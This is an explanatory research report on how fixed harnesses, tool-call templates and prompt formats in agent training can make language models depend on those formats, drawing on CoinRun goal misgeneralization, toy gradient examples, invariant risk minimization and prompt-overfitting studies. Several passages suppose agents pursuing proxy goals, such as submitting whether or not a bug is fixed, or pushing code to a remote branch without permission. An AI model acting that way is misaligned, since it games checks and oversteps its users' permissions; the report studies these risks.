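# Uniform harnesses and interaction formats in the training of language-model agents

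## What surrounds a language model in an agent environment

A language-model agent is a large language model that works on a task in steps. The model writes a command, a program runs it, and the model reads the result as text before writing again. Developers use such agents to repair software, browse the web and manage email, and they train models for this work on thousands of practice tasks. These tasks differ in content but often share the same setup. Every task may use the same command syntax, result layout and step limit. A model trained this way is never trained on a task without that format, and it may learn something from the format as well as from the task.

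### Environment, harness and interaction format

An *environment* consists of a task, the world the agent acts on, and the rule that scores the result. For coding agents, the world is typically a sandbox, an isolated workspace with files and a terminal; *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) also includes a web interface. The *harness* is the software between the model and the environment. It supplies the prompts, defines the tools, parses the model's output, controls how much of the history the model sees, and runs the loop that connects these steps. Many papers call it a "scaffold".

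*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the loop. An episode starts from a task prompt *x*. At turn *t*, the model π samples an action *a*ₜ ∼ π(· | *x*, *a*₁…*a*ₜ₋₁, *o*₁…*o*ₜ₋₁), and the environment returns an observation *o*ₜ. The episode ends when the agent emits a finish action or reaches a maximum number of turns. A verifier then assigns a score of 0 or 1 to the trajectory, which is the whole sequence of actions and observations. The harness has no symbol in this notation, but it determines what text *x*, *a* and *o* stand for.

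The harness defines the *action space*, which is the set of actions the agent may take, such as any shell command or a short list of named tools. The *tool-call template* is the fixed syntax for describing tools, calling them and returning their results, and the *observation format* is the layout in which the model receives those results. The *prompt template* is the fixed text around each task, which gives the agent's role, its rules and the required form of a reply. Prompt templates vary widely in length. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) contrast two in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*: one of about 200 words that specifies only an output format, and one of about 2,000 words that adds worked examples and a procedure for planning and replanning.

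The *horizon* is either the number of turns an episode takes or the maximum allowed. These can differ widely. Li and colleagues allowed 100 interactions per episode, but the models they trained typically stopped within about 40. *Interaction format* is the general term for how a harness writes down the task, the actions and the observations, as opposed to what the task is.

### One bug under two harnesses

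Suppose a repository contains a function, `parse_date`, that crashes on an empty string, and someone files an issue asking for it to return `None` instead. The two harnesses in this invented example are real and widely used.

mini-swe-agent is deliberately small. Its core loop takes about 100 lines of code, according to Gulati (2025), in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, and its only tool is bash, the standard Unix command shell. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, reproduces the system prompt from its own copy of the harness. Each reply must contain a passage of reasoning and exactly one code block with one command. Every command starts from the root of the workspace, because a change of directory does not carry over to the next turn. The harness runs each action as an independent process, a choice that the project's description on PyPI, the Python package index, credits with making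 the agent more stable.

OpenHands is larger and has typed tools, meaning that each tool has a name and a declared list of parameters. Li and colleagues used three of them: `execute_bash` runs a command, `str_replace_editor` views and edits files, and `finish` ends the episode. The same repair then looks like this:

| Step | Plain shell, as in mini-swe-agent | Typed tools, as in OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
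| Find the function | `grep -rn "def parse_date" .` | `execute_bash`, with `command` set to `grep -rn "def parse_date" /workspace` |
| Read it | `sed -n '35,60p' utils/dates.py` | `str_replace_editor`, with `command` set to `view`, the file's `path`, and `view_range` set to `[35, 60]` |
| Repair it | `sed -i '42i\    if not text: return None' utils/dates.py` | `str_replace_editor`, with `command` set to `str_replace`, the same `path`, the function's first line as `old_str`, and that line plus the new check as `new_str` |
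| Test the repair | `cd tests && python -m pytest test_dates.py` | `execute_bash`, with `command` set to `cd /workspace/tests && python -m pytest test_dates.py` |
| Stop | A command that prints a fixed completion phrase and then the patch | `finish`, with a `message` that sums up the work |

Harnesses also differ in how they return results to the model. *CodeTracer* (2026) includes a template in the style of mini-swe-agent that puts a command's return code and output in separate labelled wrappers. The model sees the whole output if it is shorter than 10,000 characters. Otherwise, it sees the first and last 5,000 characters and a count of what the harness cut. If the model replies with two code blocks, the harness returns an error message with an instruction to provide exactly one action. In OpenHands, an edit fails unless the old text matches exactly one passage in the file, and a bash call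 times out after 120 seconds without output.

The issue, repository, bug, tests, score and plan of work are the same in both columns. The action space differs, and with it the call syntax, the way to express an edit, the layout of results, the possible errors and the signal that ends the episode. The standing instructions also differ. The OpenHands prompt that Li and colleagues used has sections on efficiency, version control and security. It prescribes a workflow from exploration to verification and forbids pushing code to a remote branch unless the user asks. Replacing one harness with another can therefore change some rules of conduct as well as the syntax.

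A harness's name does not determine its format. EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit whose loop mirrors mini-swe-agent's, accepts the bash command as a structured tool call by default but can be set to use other protocols. *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026) lists another OpenHands tool, `think`, which records reasoning and does not affect the workspace. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) examined the OpenHands code of July 2026 and found that the default tools were a terminal, a file editor, a task tracker and a browser. Two experiments "under OpenHands" may therefore have used noticeably different tools.

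### How developers train agents, and where they test them

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate recorded trajectories, usually those of a stronger model. Li and colleagues ran a teacher model on 2,338 bug-fixing tasks, kept the 684 trajectories whose patches passed the tests, and trained smaller models on them. The training objective raises the probability of each token the teacher wrote, given everything before it. *Orchard*, an open framework for training agents (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026), follows the standard practice of excluding the environment's replies from this objective, so the model learns to predict only reasoning and actions. Because the actions include their call syntax, fine-tuning trains the model directly on the harness's syntax as well as on the decisions that the syntax expresses.

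In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and the training algorithm raises the probability of the actions it took in the higher-scoring ones. GRPO, a common algorithm of this kind, compares attempts within a group at the same task, with eight attempts per group in Li and colleagues' runs. If all attempts in a group succeed or all fail, the comparison yields zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. Peng and colleagues set out to reduce this waste. No recorded text serves as a reference answer, so the format matters through its consequences, as when a malformed call makes the agent lose a turn or the whole episode.

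Four test beds recur in the experiments on formats.

- SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 Python repositories, which human reviewers checked. The agent receives a GitHub issue and the code as it stood at the time, and a task counts as resolved only if the patch passes the tests.
- Terminal-Bench covers a broader range of work in a terminal. Peng and colleagues use its version 2.0 to test agents outside the repair of GitHub issues.
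- ALFWorld sets household tasks, such as finding an object and putting it somewhere, in a simulated home that the agent moves through by text commands. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, train on it alongside science and function-calling tasks.
- BabyAI is a small grid world in which an agent follows instructions such as going to a ball of a given colour.

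As of September 2026, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed", and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports growing contamination, meaning that test material has appeared in models' training data. SWE-bench Verified scores are a poor measure of how good a model is at programming. They can still be used to compare two harnesses or two training sets, because both are tested on the same flawed tasks. This report uses the scores only for such comparisons.

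### Why formats become uniform

Much of the uniformity comes from shared software. PSRL's *SWE Agentic RL* documents a training library that runs mini-swe-agent in every practice episode until the agent submits, runs out of turns or times out, then applies the patch and runs the tests. A team that adopts this recipe and adds a thousand tasks gets them all in the same format, even though it never decided to make them uniform.

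A common interface allows the same format to be used across different subjects. *You don't need long context* (2026) uses mini-swe-agent for software and terminal tasks. For its remaining benchmarks, it uses a generalized version with new instructions and submission rules but the same agent loop and bash interface. Peng and colleagues made a similar choice for web browsing. They chose a generic loop with 13 tools in OpenAI's tool-calling format over a specialized browser harness, partly to avoid confusing the effects of the harness with those of the training data, and partly to train agents the same way across domains.

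Cost is another reason developers collect data mostly under one harness. Peng and colleagues recorded trajectories under both mini-swe-agent and OpenHands, but 94,972 of their 107,185 bug-fixing trajectories (89%) come from mini-swe-agent. They used only mini-swe-agent for the largest source of tasks because they had seen no meaningful difference in performance between the two harnesses there, and the lighter one was more practical at scale. They then discarded trajectories with unparsable actions or with calls to tools that the harness did not define. This filtering is sensible, but it also removes most of the remaining deviation from the format. Li and colleagues collected and tested everything under OpenHands, which they list as a limitation because their gains might not carry over to other kinds of agent work.

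Zhu and colleagues also make a scientific argument for uniformity, pointing out that the harness may be responsible when two models get different scores on an agent benchmark. If a model adds a stray comma to a tool call, a strict parser counts a failure, while a lenient one repairs the call and lets the episode continue. They propose fixing the harness and the execution environment during evaluation so that only the model varies. SWE-bench already does something similar on its "Bash Only" leaderboard, where all models run under one mini-swe-agent configuration that the maintainers choose not to tune for higher scores.

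Zhu and colleagues limit their proposal to measurement, not training, and want deployed products to go on varying their prompts, tools and memory. In practice, measurement and training are hard to separate. A reference harness for evaluation gives developers an obvious reason to train on it, and a model trained that way could score well on the reference harness but perform worse in the varied products people use. These projects are all open, and they leave it unclear how uniform the large AI companies' training environments are.

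### The coin at the end of the level

The worry about features that never vary has a well-known precedent in CoinRun, a simple platform game that researchers built to study generalization. A character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the original design, in which the coin is always at the far right. The levels otherwise vary widely, because a program generates each one.

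In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the only reward was 10 for getting a coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, and the agents had learned to go right. A goal like this, which earns as much reward as the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere, is called a *proxy goal*.

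Langosco and colleagues call the failure goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new environment. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent does nothing sensible there. Their formal definition requires that the reward in the new environment be low and that the agent's trajectories be, on average, more probable under a mixture of goal-pursuing policies than under a mixture of policies that optimize nothing.

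Later work repeated the result and gives a rough idea of its size. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The difference may reflect only the agent's skill at staying alive. In Langosco and colleagues' own baseline comparison, the coin may have had slightly more influence, since their agents missed it somewhat less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have.

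Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made Langosco and colleagues' agents go for it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. An endless supply of new layouts had not achieved this, because the layouts never varied the coin's position.

Many features of agent training could be like the coin's position in CoinRun. Any part of the interaction format that a developer could set differently is a *structural factor*, and a structural factor with the same value in every training environment is a *constant factor*. The comparison with CoinRun is inexact because a tool-call template is not a place an agent can run to. A model that has only ever used one template might perform worse with another, and scores do fall sharply when researchers swap harnesses.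 The format might also become a *cue*, a feature that changes what the model does whether or not that feature is relevant to the task. Or the model might learn to pursue a goal that earned reward under that format, such as reaching the submission step whether or not the bug is fixed, and only this would strictly repeat what happened in CoinRun.

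## How a feature that never varies can affect what is learned

A constant factor cannot predict success within a training set. If every episode uses the same tool-call template, the template appears both in the episodes that earn reward and in those that don't. Training can still make the model's behavior depend on the template, because gradient descent adjusts every weight that could have reduced the error on the training examples. These include weights that act on features that are always present, whether or not those features correlate with success.

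A model can come to depend on a constant feature in at least four ways. It can tie part of a general lesson to the feature, use the feature to choose between kinds of behaviour, or learn the feature too narrowly when it is a real requirement. The feature can also make two goals impossible to tell apart.

### An absorbed offset

The smallest model that shows the effect outputs *b* + *u*·*c*, where *c* is the value of the format feature, *u* is its weight, and *b* is a general term that applies whatever the format. In every training example, *c* is 3 and the right output is 1. Gradient descent starts from *b* = *u* = 0 and minimizes ½(*b* + 3*u* − 1)².

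The error is *e* = *b* + 3*u* − 1. The gradient is *e* for *b* and 3*e* for *u*, so each step moves *u* three times as far as *b*, and *u* = 3*b* throughout. The error reaches zero when *b* + 9*b* = 1, which gives *b* = 0.1 and *u* = 0.3. With the format present, the output is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, which is correct. Without it (*c* = 0), the output is only 0.1, because nine tenths of what the model learned depends on a feature irrelevant to the task.

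This solution fits the data no better than *b* = 1 and *u* = 0. Every pair with *b* + 3*u* = 1 fits perfectly, and gradient descent from zero ends at the pair with the smallest *b*² + *u*². A constant of size *k* contributes *k*²/(1 + *k*²) of the output, so a constant feature with a strong internal representation contributes more than one with a weak representation.

Now let *c* be 3 in half the examples and −3 in the other half. The average gradient is *b* − 1 with respect to *b* and 9*u* with respect to *u*. The weight *u* starts at zero and stays there, while *b* rises to 1, so the output is correct for any value of *c*. Any two different values of *c* eventually lead to the same endpoint, but training takes far longer when the values are similar. If *c* alternates between 3 and 2.9, training first approaches roughly the old solution, and the remaining error then shrinks nearly 4,000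 times more slowly than with 3 and −3. Cosmetic variation in a template might therefore achieve little in a training run of realistic length.

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) proved a related result for a simple control problem. Their agent observes the state through two sets of features. One set encodes the state the same way in every level, and the other encodes it differently in each. With a single training level, the agent can rely on either set. After *m* levels, the smallest solution that fits them all puts *m*/(*m* + 1) of the correct response on the shared features, which is half with one level and nine tenths with nine. This solution's expected loss on new levels falls roughly as 1/(*m* + 1)². The proof assumes that the levels' encodings are orthogonal to one another. The level-specific features also carry information about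 the state, which a fixed template does not, so the theorem resembles the toy example but does not prove it.

Language models show something similar. In a toy experiment in *Inoculation Prompting*, all the training replies were in Spanish and in capital letters, and each followed the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When tested without the instruction, the model wrote in English but still in capitals. This corresponds to starting the linear example with *u* = 1/3, where the output is already correct, so there is no error to reduce and *b* never changes. That instruction had a relevant meaning, which a tool-call template usually lacks. But Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, report that a fixed arbitrary prompt can also stop a learned trait from appearing when the prompt is absent, an effect they call conditionalization.

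### A switch between kinds of behaviour

A feature that is constant across agent environments is rarely constant across everything a developer trains on. The same model also learns from chat, where a good reply looks quite different. Suppose that 30% of all training examples carry the agent format, and that every agent example has it and no other example does. The presence of the format then settles which kind of training applies. The information it carries is

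−0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.7 log₂ 0.7 ≈ 0.88 bits,

where an even split would give 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two kinds. The format is useless for predicting which agent episodes succeed, but very useful for predicting whether to issue a command or to write a paragraph to a user. A model can lower its training error by making its behaviour conditional on it.

The calculation measures the information available to the model, which may be more than the model uses. The content of a task is also informative, since a request to repair a repository rarely resembles a request for advice. The format is probably easier to pick up because it is identical every time. If developers used the format in only half of their agent examples, it would carry about 0.31 bits, and the model would have to rely on content for the rest.

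*CHART* (2026) shows how closely a trained habit can be tied to the training harness. Reinforcement learning under one harness taught a search agent to issue several searches in parallel. It did so on 91% of turns under that harness, on 45% under other harnesses that also included a request for parallel search, and on 2% under harnesses without one. The 2% figure is weak evidence, because an agent has little reason to search in parallel without a request. The fall from 91% to 45% is stronger evidence, because the request was still present. Either a switch or an absorbed offset could explain that fall. An offset should fade gradually as a format moves away from the one used in training, while a switch should flip at some boundary, but averages over groups of harnesses don't show which happened.

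Even when training deliberately ties a behaviour to one cue, it is hard to keep similar cues from triggering it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes an attempt to tie unwanted behaviour to a special token. After fine-tuning on risky advice, the model misbehaved more under prompts that resembled the training prompts but lacked the token. These prompts had made no difference before the fine-tuning. Negating the training prompt often still elicited the behaviour, though the strength of the effect varied widely between runs. A model that has learned to respond to an agent format may therefore respond to text that only looks like that format, and may fail to respond to a new format with the same function.

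### A convention learned too narrowly

Some features that never vary still affect reward. Malformed tool calls waste turns, so training ought to teach correct syntax. But the model may learn this lesson too narrowly. When the syntax is always the same, the rules "write calls in whatever syntax the prompt specifies" and "write calls in this syntax" produce the same text in every training episode. The narrower rule is plausibly easier to learn, because the model can follow it without reading the tool descriptions.

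The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) says that a model trained in a single fixed harness often learns to solve tasks under that harness's conventions. It lists three symptoms: parsing failures rise when the call protocol changes, behaviour degrades when the history is rearranged, and the model fails to plan for itself in harnesses that don't prompt it to reflect or tell it when to stop. In each case the model relied on something that worked throughout training.

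Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, tested the idea under much tighter control. They trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, on MiniWoB++, a collection of miniature web tasks. The prompt listed every available action with a one-letter code, and the model chose one by its letter. After training, they changed how the prompt presented the tasks but kept the actions, their effects and the rewards the same. They computed the optimal policy for each presentation and confirmed that it did not change.

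| Presentation | States where the model's top choice changed | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0% | 85.0% |
| Action menu as a list | 9.2% | 86.0% |
| Letters reassigned, in three ways | 25.3% to 30.0% | 57.1% to 68.2% |
| Observation fields in reverse order | 52.0% | 19.2% |

Reassigning the letters should not affect a model that finds the best action and then reads off the letter beside it. Performance fell, which suggests that this model partly relied on the familiar letters. Reversing the fields lowered performance far more, although the prompt still contained the same information, and turning the menu into a list did not lower it at all. The relative size of these effects would have been hard to predict.

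The drops alone do not show that training caused the sensitivity, because the base model may also have handled reversed fields badly. In another experiment, which gives more direct evidence about the cause, Mu and colleagues trained six copies of the model, each under a different harness, and compared each copy's action preferences with the optimal ones under all six. Under each harness, the copy trained under it had the preferences closest to optimal. Training had made the preferences specific to the harness, at least for one small model on three families of simple tasks.

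### Goals that no episode separates

Aims can be underdetermined in the same way as syntax. Suppose every practice repair ends with a run of hidden tests. "Fix what the user reported" and "produce a patch that this kind of checker accepts" earn the same reward as long as the tests are good. So does "fix what the user reported when the work arrives in this format, and otherwise do something else". Reward cannot distinguish between these aims, just as it could not distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the right-hand end of the level in CoinRun. Which aim the agent learns depends on something else, such as what pretraining has made easy to learn.

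*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the term "distinguishing level" for what is missing, a level where pursuing the proxy goal reduces reward. The methods it tests choose training levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's return. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret on distinguishing levels, so in most of the experiments the methods picked these levels more often than random sampling would. In the Cheese in the Corner environment, when only 1% of the levels were distinguishing, agents trained with any of these methods learned the intended goal, while agents trained on randomly sampled levels did not.

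If the feature that separates two goals is constant, no existing episode distinguishes them, so choosing differently among those episodes can't help, and someone has to build new ones that vary the feature. A constant format doesn't create a rival goal by itself, though. Some other aim must also earn reward under that format, and a template for JSON calls doesn't obviously provide one. A scoring procedure that never changes is a more likely source.

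### Why invariance methods do not remove constants

Machine learning has methods for making a model ignore unreliable features, and one might hope that they would deal with formats. The best known is invariant risk minimization, or IRM, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed for prediction problems. An "environment" in this literature is a data set collected under one set of conditions. The method splits a predictor into a representation Φ of the input and a classifier *w* on top of it, and solves

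minimize Σₑ *R*ᵉ(*w* ∘ Φ), subject to *w* being optimal on top of Φ in every training environment *e*,

where *R*ᵉ is the error in environment *e*. Ordinary training minimizes the pooled error without the constraint.

In one example from the IRM paper, the target *Y* equals a cause *X*₁ plus noise of variance σ², and a second variable *X*₂ equals *Y* plus noise of variance 1. A regression of *Y* on both variables gives *X*₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1), which is 0.91 in an environment with σ² = 10 and 0.95 in one with σ² = 20. Because the optimal weights differ between the environments, IRM's constraint rules this predictor out. A regression on *X*₁ alone gives a weight of 1 in both environments, so it satisfies the constraint. IRM thus uses the variation in *X*₂'s weight to identify it as unreliable.

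A constant feature never varies in this way. In the linear example, *b* = 0.1 and *u* = 0.3 give the right output in every training environment, so they can't be improved on in any of them and the constraint holds. The practical version of IRM replaces the constraint with a penalty on the gradient of each environment's error with respect to a scale factor on the output, and that gradient is also zero here. The solution that depends on the format therefore gets exactly the same score as *b* = 1 and *u* = 0 and looks just as invariant. IRM compares environments only where their representations overlap, and no training environment contains an example without the format.

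Arjovsky and colleagues state that their method needs diverse environments, and that two random subsets of one data set are not diverse. Similarly, a thousand bug-fixing tasks under mini-swe-agent provide no diversity of harness.

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) calculate how many training environments IRM needs in a model with two sorts of features. Invariant features have the same relation to the label everywhere, while *d*ₑ environmental features have a relation that changes between environments. In the linear case, with unlimited data from each of *E* environments, IRM's optimum is the predictor that uses only the invariant features if and only if *E* > *d*ₑ. Otherwise, some predictor that relies on environmental features satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower error than the invariant predictor. Up to that threshold, each suitably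 different environment after the first removes one dimension of this reliance, so with 20 environmental dimensions and 5 environments, 16 dimensions remain.

Rosenfeld and colleagues' result for non-linear models is worse. They construct a predictor that matches the ideal one on all but an exponentially small part of the training data, yet behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor in environments far enough from those in training. If the environmental correlations reverse in those environments, it can be wrong almost every time. Training environments that cover the whole space would prevent this, but ordinary training should then do about as well as IRM.

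These theorems concern features correlated with the label, so they do not determine how many harnesses a developer needs. They do suggest that a better training objective is a poor substitute for varied data.

A feature can seem constant even though its contents change, as in a second example from Song and colleagues. In the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, the scoreboard and timer stay in one corner of the screen, but their digits change as the character advances. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points. Covering the scoreboard during training raised the average score on new levels from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. Similarly, a turn counter in an agent's prompt has a fixed layout, but its value tracks progress through the episode, so it can predict which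 action earns reward even when every training episode has the same counter.

### Where language models depart from the simple cases

Unlike the linear model, a language model does not start agent training from zero. Pretraining has already exposed it to shell transcripts, JSON, XML, function signatures and many other ways of writing the same thing. Suppose pretraining has brought *b* to 0.5 and left *u* at zero. Agent training then ends at *b* = 0.55 and *u* = 0.15, and the output without the format is 0.55, compared with 0.1 when *b* started at zero. Nine tenths of the new learning still depends on the format, but the older general ability remains. If this holds for language models, a model under an unfamiliar harness should fall back towards what it could do before agent training rather than become helpless.

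To test that prediction, researchers also have to run the untrained model under the new harness, which a cross-harness gap does not include. If the trained model does better than the untrained one under that harness, some of its gain has carried over. If it does worse, training has damaged an ability that the model used to have.

The toy model also treats a new format as the absence of the old one. Two formats usually share much, including command names, file paths and the alternation of action and result. If the internal representation of the new format put *c* at 2.5 instead of 0, the first version of the model would output 0.85, keeping most of what it had learned. The exact split between *b* and *u* also depends on the training algorithm. Adam, a common optimizer that rescales each weight's gradient separately, would change both equally, leaving each at 0.25.

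Other differences between the toy model and a language model make the problem worse. The fixed text of a prompt can change how a language model processes everything after it, rather than only adding a term to a sum, which makes switches easier to learn than the additive model implies. In reinforcement learning, the model's own actions also determine which states it learns from. The arithmetic shows that dependence on a constant is possible and that gradient descent can favour it, but the strength of that dependence in a particular language model has to be measured.

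### Malformed actions, lost skill and changed conduct

A lower score under a new format can have several causes, and the remedies differ.

The model may write *malformed actions*, which the new harness cannot parse. Its plan may still be sound, and a more lenient parser or a short example might restore the score. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models that call tools, shows how such failures can mislead. An early version of its prompt demonstrated the reply format with a short labelled dialogue. Models copied the speaker label into their replies, and the parser rejected them. This happened at different rates in different harnesses, so part of the apparent difference in tool use came from how often models copied the label. The researchers removed the labels from the demonstration and made the parser strip any that still appeared in replies.

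*Lost skill* means that the actions are valid but worse. The experiment with reversed observation fields rules out malformed actions, because Mu and colleagues read the model's choice only from the letters on the menu. "Lost" is a loose word, since the same weights still succeed on 85.0% of tasks when the fields return to their old order. A harness with worse tools can also lower a score without any failure by the model. Mu and colleagues separate the two effects by writing the return as a ceiling minus a mismatch. The ceiling is the best return any policy could achieve under the harness, and the mismatch is the return lost through the model's own choices. Their measure of return includes a penalty for departing from the base model's choices. Reversing the fields left the ceiling at about 0.44 and raised the mismatch from 0.015 to 0.484, so all of the loss came from the model's choices.

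*Changed aims or conduct* means the model remains competent but does something different, such as dropping a habit, ignoring a rule it used to follow, or pursuing a proxy goal. The search agent that stopped searching in parallel had changed its conduct, whether or not its answers got worse. A task score can miss this, because an agent that repairs the bug and also pushes its code to a remote branch without permission passes the same tests as one that asks first.

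## Tool-call syntax, tool names and prompt templates

Tool-call syntax, tool names and the prompt template can all stay the same throughout training. Since 2024, researchers have changed all three after training to test how much agents depend on them.

### The parts of a tool-call template

*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) divides a tool-call template into three parts. The *tool definitions* list the tools the model may use, typically with each tool's name, description and parameters. The *call* is what the model writes to use a tool. The *response* is the tool's result, in a wrapper that marks it as a result.

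Each part can take many forms. A definition may be a JSON object, a paragraph of plain English or a function signature in the style of the programming language TypeScript. A call may look like a line of Python. Here is the `parse_date` repair from the earlier example as a call in JSON:

```json
{"name": "str_replace_editor",
 "arguments": {
   "command": "str_replace",
   "path": "/workspace/utils/dates.py",
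   "old_str": "def parse_date(text):",
   "new_str": "def parse_date(text):\n    if text == \"\":\n        return None"}}
```

And here is the same call in an XML style, with invented tag names, since real harnesses each have their own:

```xml
<call tool="str_replace_editor">
  <command>str_replace</command>
  <path>/workspace/utils/dates.py</path>
  <old_str>def parse_date(text):</old_str>
  <new_str>def parse_date(text):
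    if text == "":
        return None</new_str>
</call>
```

JSON puts the new code into one quoted string, so the model has to write every line break as `\n` and put a backslash before every quotation mark. In a long edit, one missing backslash can make the whole call unreadable. The XML style leaves the code as it is, and the Qwen Team designed an XML-style format called `qwen3_coder` for this reason. (A strict XML parser would have its own problem with code that contains a `<`.)

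### Early evidence from altered prompts

*Agent-FLAN* (2024) was an early report that models overfitted during supervised fine-tuning to the formats common in agent data at the time. These were JSON and ReAct, a format that alternates labelled passages of reasoning and action.

Later work tested such models by altering the prompts of ALFWorld, the simulated household. *AgentRefine* (2025) changed the order of the action descriptions, but not the actions themselves, and found that this could hurt fine-tuned agents. *AgentRM* (2025) applied five perturbations, which cut the AgentGym model's score by 25.6 points and the Agent-FLAN model's by 30.3. Agent-FLAN lost more even though its developers had identified the problem, which suggests that the problem was hard to fix even once it was known. But a drop measured after training could also reflect a weakness that the model had before training.

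Aissi, Romac and colleagues (October 2024) provide better evidence on the cause. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, they trained small models with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, in two text environments, BabyAI-Text and TWC. BabyAI-Text is a version of the BabyAI grid world that describes in sentences what the agent sees. In TWC, the agent tidies a house by putting objects where they belong.

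Every prompt contained the possible actions, the goal, the current observation and the agent's inventory. The researchers presented this information in four ways: as labelled sections, as the same sections in a different order, between XML-like tags, and as continuous prose. They define *prompt overfitting* as a significant fall in expected reward when a model trained on one formulation is given another.

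The agent did not write its actions freely. The harness gave the model a list of possible actions *A* and computed how probable the model found the text of each one. The probability of choosing action *a* after prompt *p* was

π(*a* | *p*) = P(*a* | *p*)^(1/|*a*|) / Σ P(*a*′ | *p*)^(1/|*a*′|),

where P is the model's probability for the whole text of the action, |*a*| is the number of tokens in it, and the sum runs over all actions *a*′ in *A*. The exponent stops short actions from winning merely because they are short. With this rule, every action is valid, whatever the prompt looks like.

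After training on the labelled sections alone, the two smaller Flan-T5 models, with 78 million and 780 million parameters, solved more than 90% of TWC tasks under that formulation. Success fell by about 30% in TWC when the prompt became continuous prose, and by about as much in BabyAI-Text when it used tags. Larger models, which the researchers tested only in TWC, also lost ground:

| Prompt at test | Flan-T5, 2.7 billion parameters | Llama, 7 billion parameters |
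|---|---|---|
| Labelled sections, as in training | 93% | 90% |
| Same sections in another order | 89% | 72% |
| Sections between tags | 84% | 75% |
| Continuous prose | 74% | 79% |

Llama performed worst when the sections were only reordered, while Flan-T5 performed well with reordered sections and worst with prose. A developer therefore could not have predicted from one model which change would most harm the other.

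Aissi and colleagues also tested the models before training. The untrained 780-million model performed about equally well under all four formulations, with an average success rate of 38% in TWC and 41% in BabyAI-Text, and a chi-squared test found no significant difference among them. After training on one formulation, the same test found a significant difference in both environments (*p* = 0.045 and *p* = 0.0015), so training created this model's sensitivity to the formulation. The 78-million model was already sensitive before training, so its later drops are weaker evidence that training causes the sensitivity.

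In TWC, most of the new skill carried over to the other prompts. The 78-million-parameter model averaged 28% across all four formulations before training and 80% after training on one of them. Even if it scored 100% on that one, it must have averaged at least 73% on the other three. This fits the partial loss expected from the linear example. The gain was smaller in BabyAI-Text, where the same model's average rose only from 25% to 38%.

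### Several prompts, or one representation

One obvious remedy is to train on all four formulations. Aissi and colleagues compared this with a contrastive loss, an extra training term that pushes the model to represent the same situation in the same way however the prompt is written. If *z*(*s*, *i*) is the model's internal representation of situation *s* under formulation *i*, the extra term is in essence

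max(0, ‖*z*(*s*, *i*) − *z*(*s*, *j*)‖² − ‖*z*(*s*, *i*) − *z*(*s*′, *i*)‖² + 1).

The term is zero once two formulations of the same situation are at least 1 closer together than two different situations in the same formulation. The agent still acted and earned reward under only one formulation, and was exposed to the others only through this loss.

Average success over the four formulations was as follows:

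| Environment and model | Untrained | One formulation | Four formulations | One, plus contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWC, 78 million | 28% | 80% | 88% | 94% |
| TWC, 780 million | 38% | 83% | 87% | 89% |
| BabyAI-Text, 78 million | 25% | 38% | 49% | 52% |
| BabyAI-Text, 780 million | 41% | 63% | 85% | 82% |

Training on four formulations raised the average in every row, though the models did not match the peak they reached when trained on a single one. It also did not fully teach them to ignore the formulation, and they did worse on a fifth one with new section names and a different order. In TWC, the 78-million-parameter model trained on four formulations solved 77% of tasks with the fifth, compared with 88% on the four it knew. With the contrastive loss, the figures were 92% and 94%.

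The internal representations of the 78-million-parameter model also grouped prompts by formulation more than by situation. Different situations under one formulation had an average cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, compared with 0.38 for one situation under two formulations. Training on one formulation or on four barely changed these figures, while the contrastive loss raised the similarity across formulations to 0.81. But the model grouped prompts by formulation before any agent training, so that training cannot have caused the grouping.

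The contrastive loss also unexpectedly improved the model's ability to count objects. A model trained with it correctly answered 52% of questions about how many objects were in a place, compared with 25% after training on four formulations and 9% before training. To use the loss, a developer must produce several versions of every situation. This is easy for a short household scene but harder for a long coding session, because each version would have to include the whole history.

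### More templates in a coding model

The Qwen Team found that command-line and code-editor harnesses, such as Cline, Qoder and OpenCode, use different tool-calling schemas, which models had trouble following reliably. Users also define their own schemas in system prompts. The team argues that many models learn from a single template and overfit to it.

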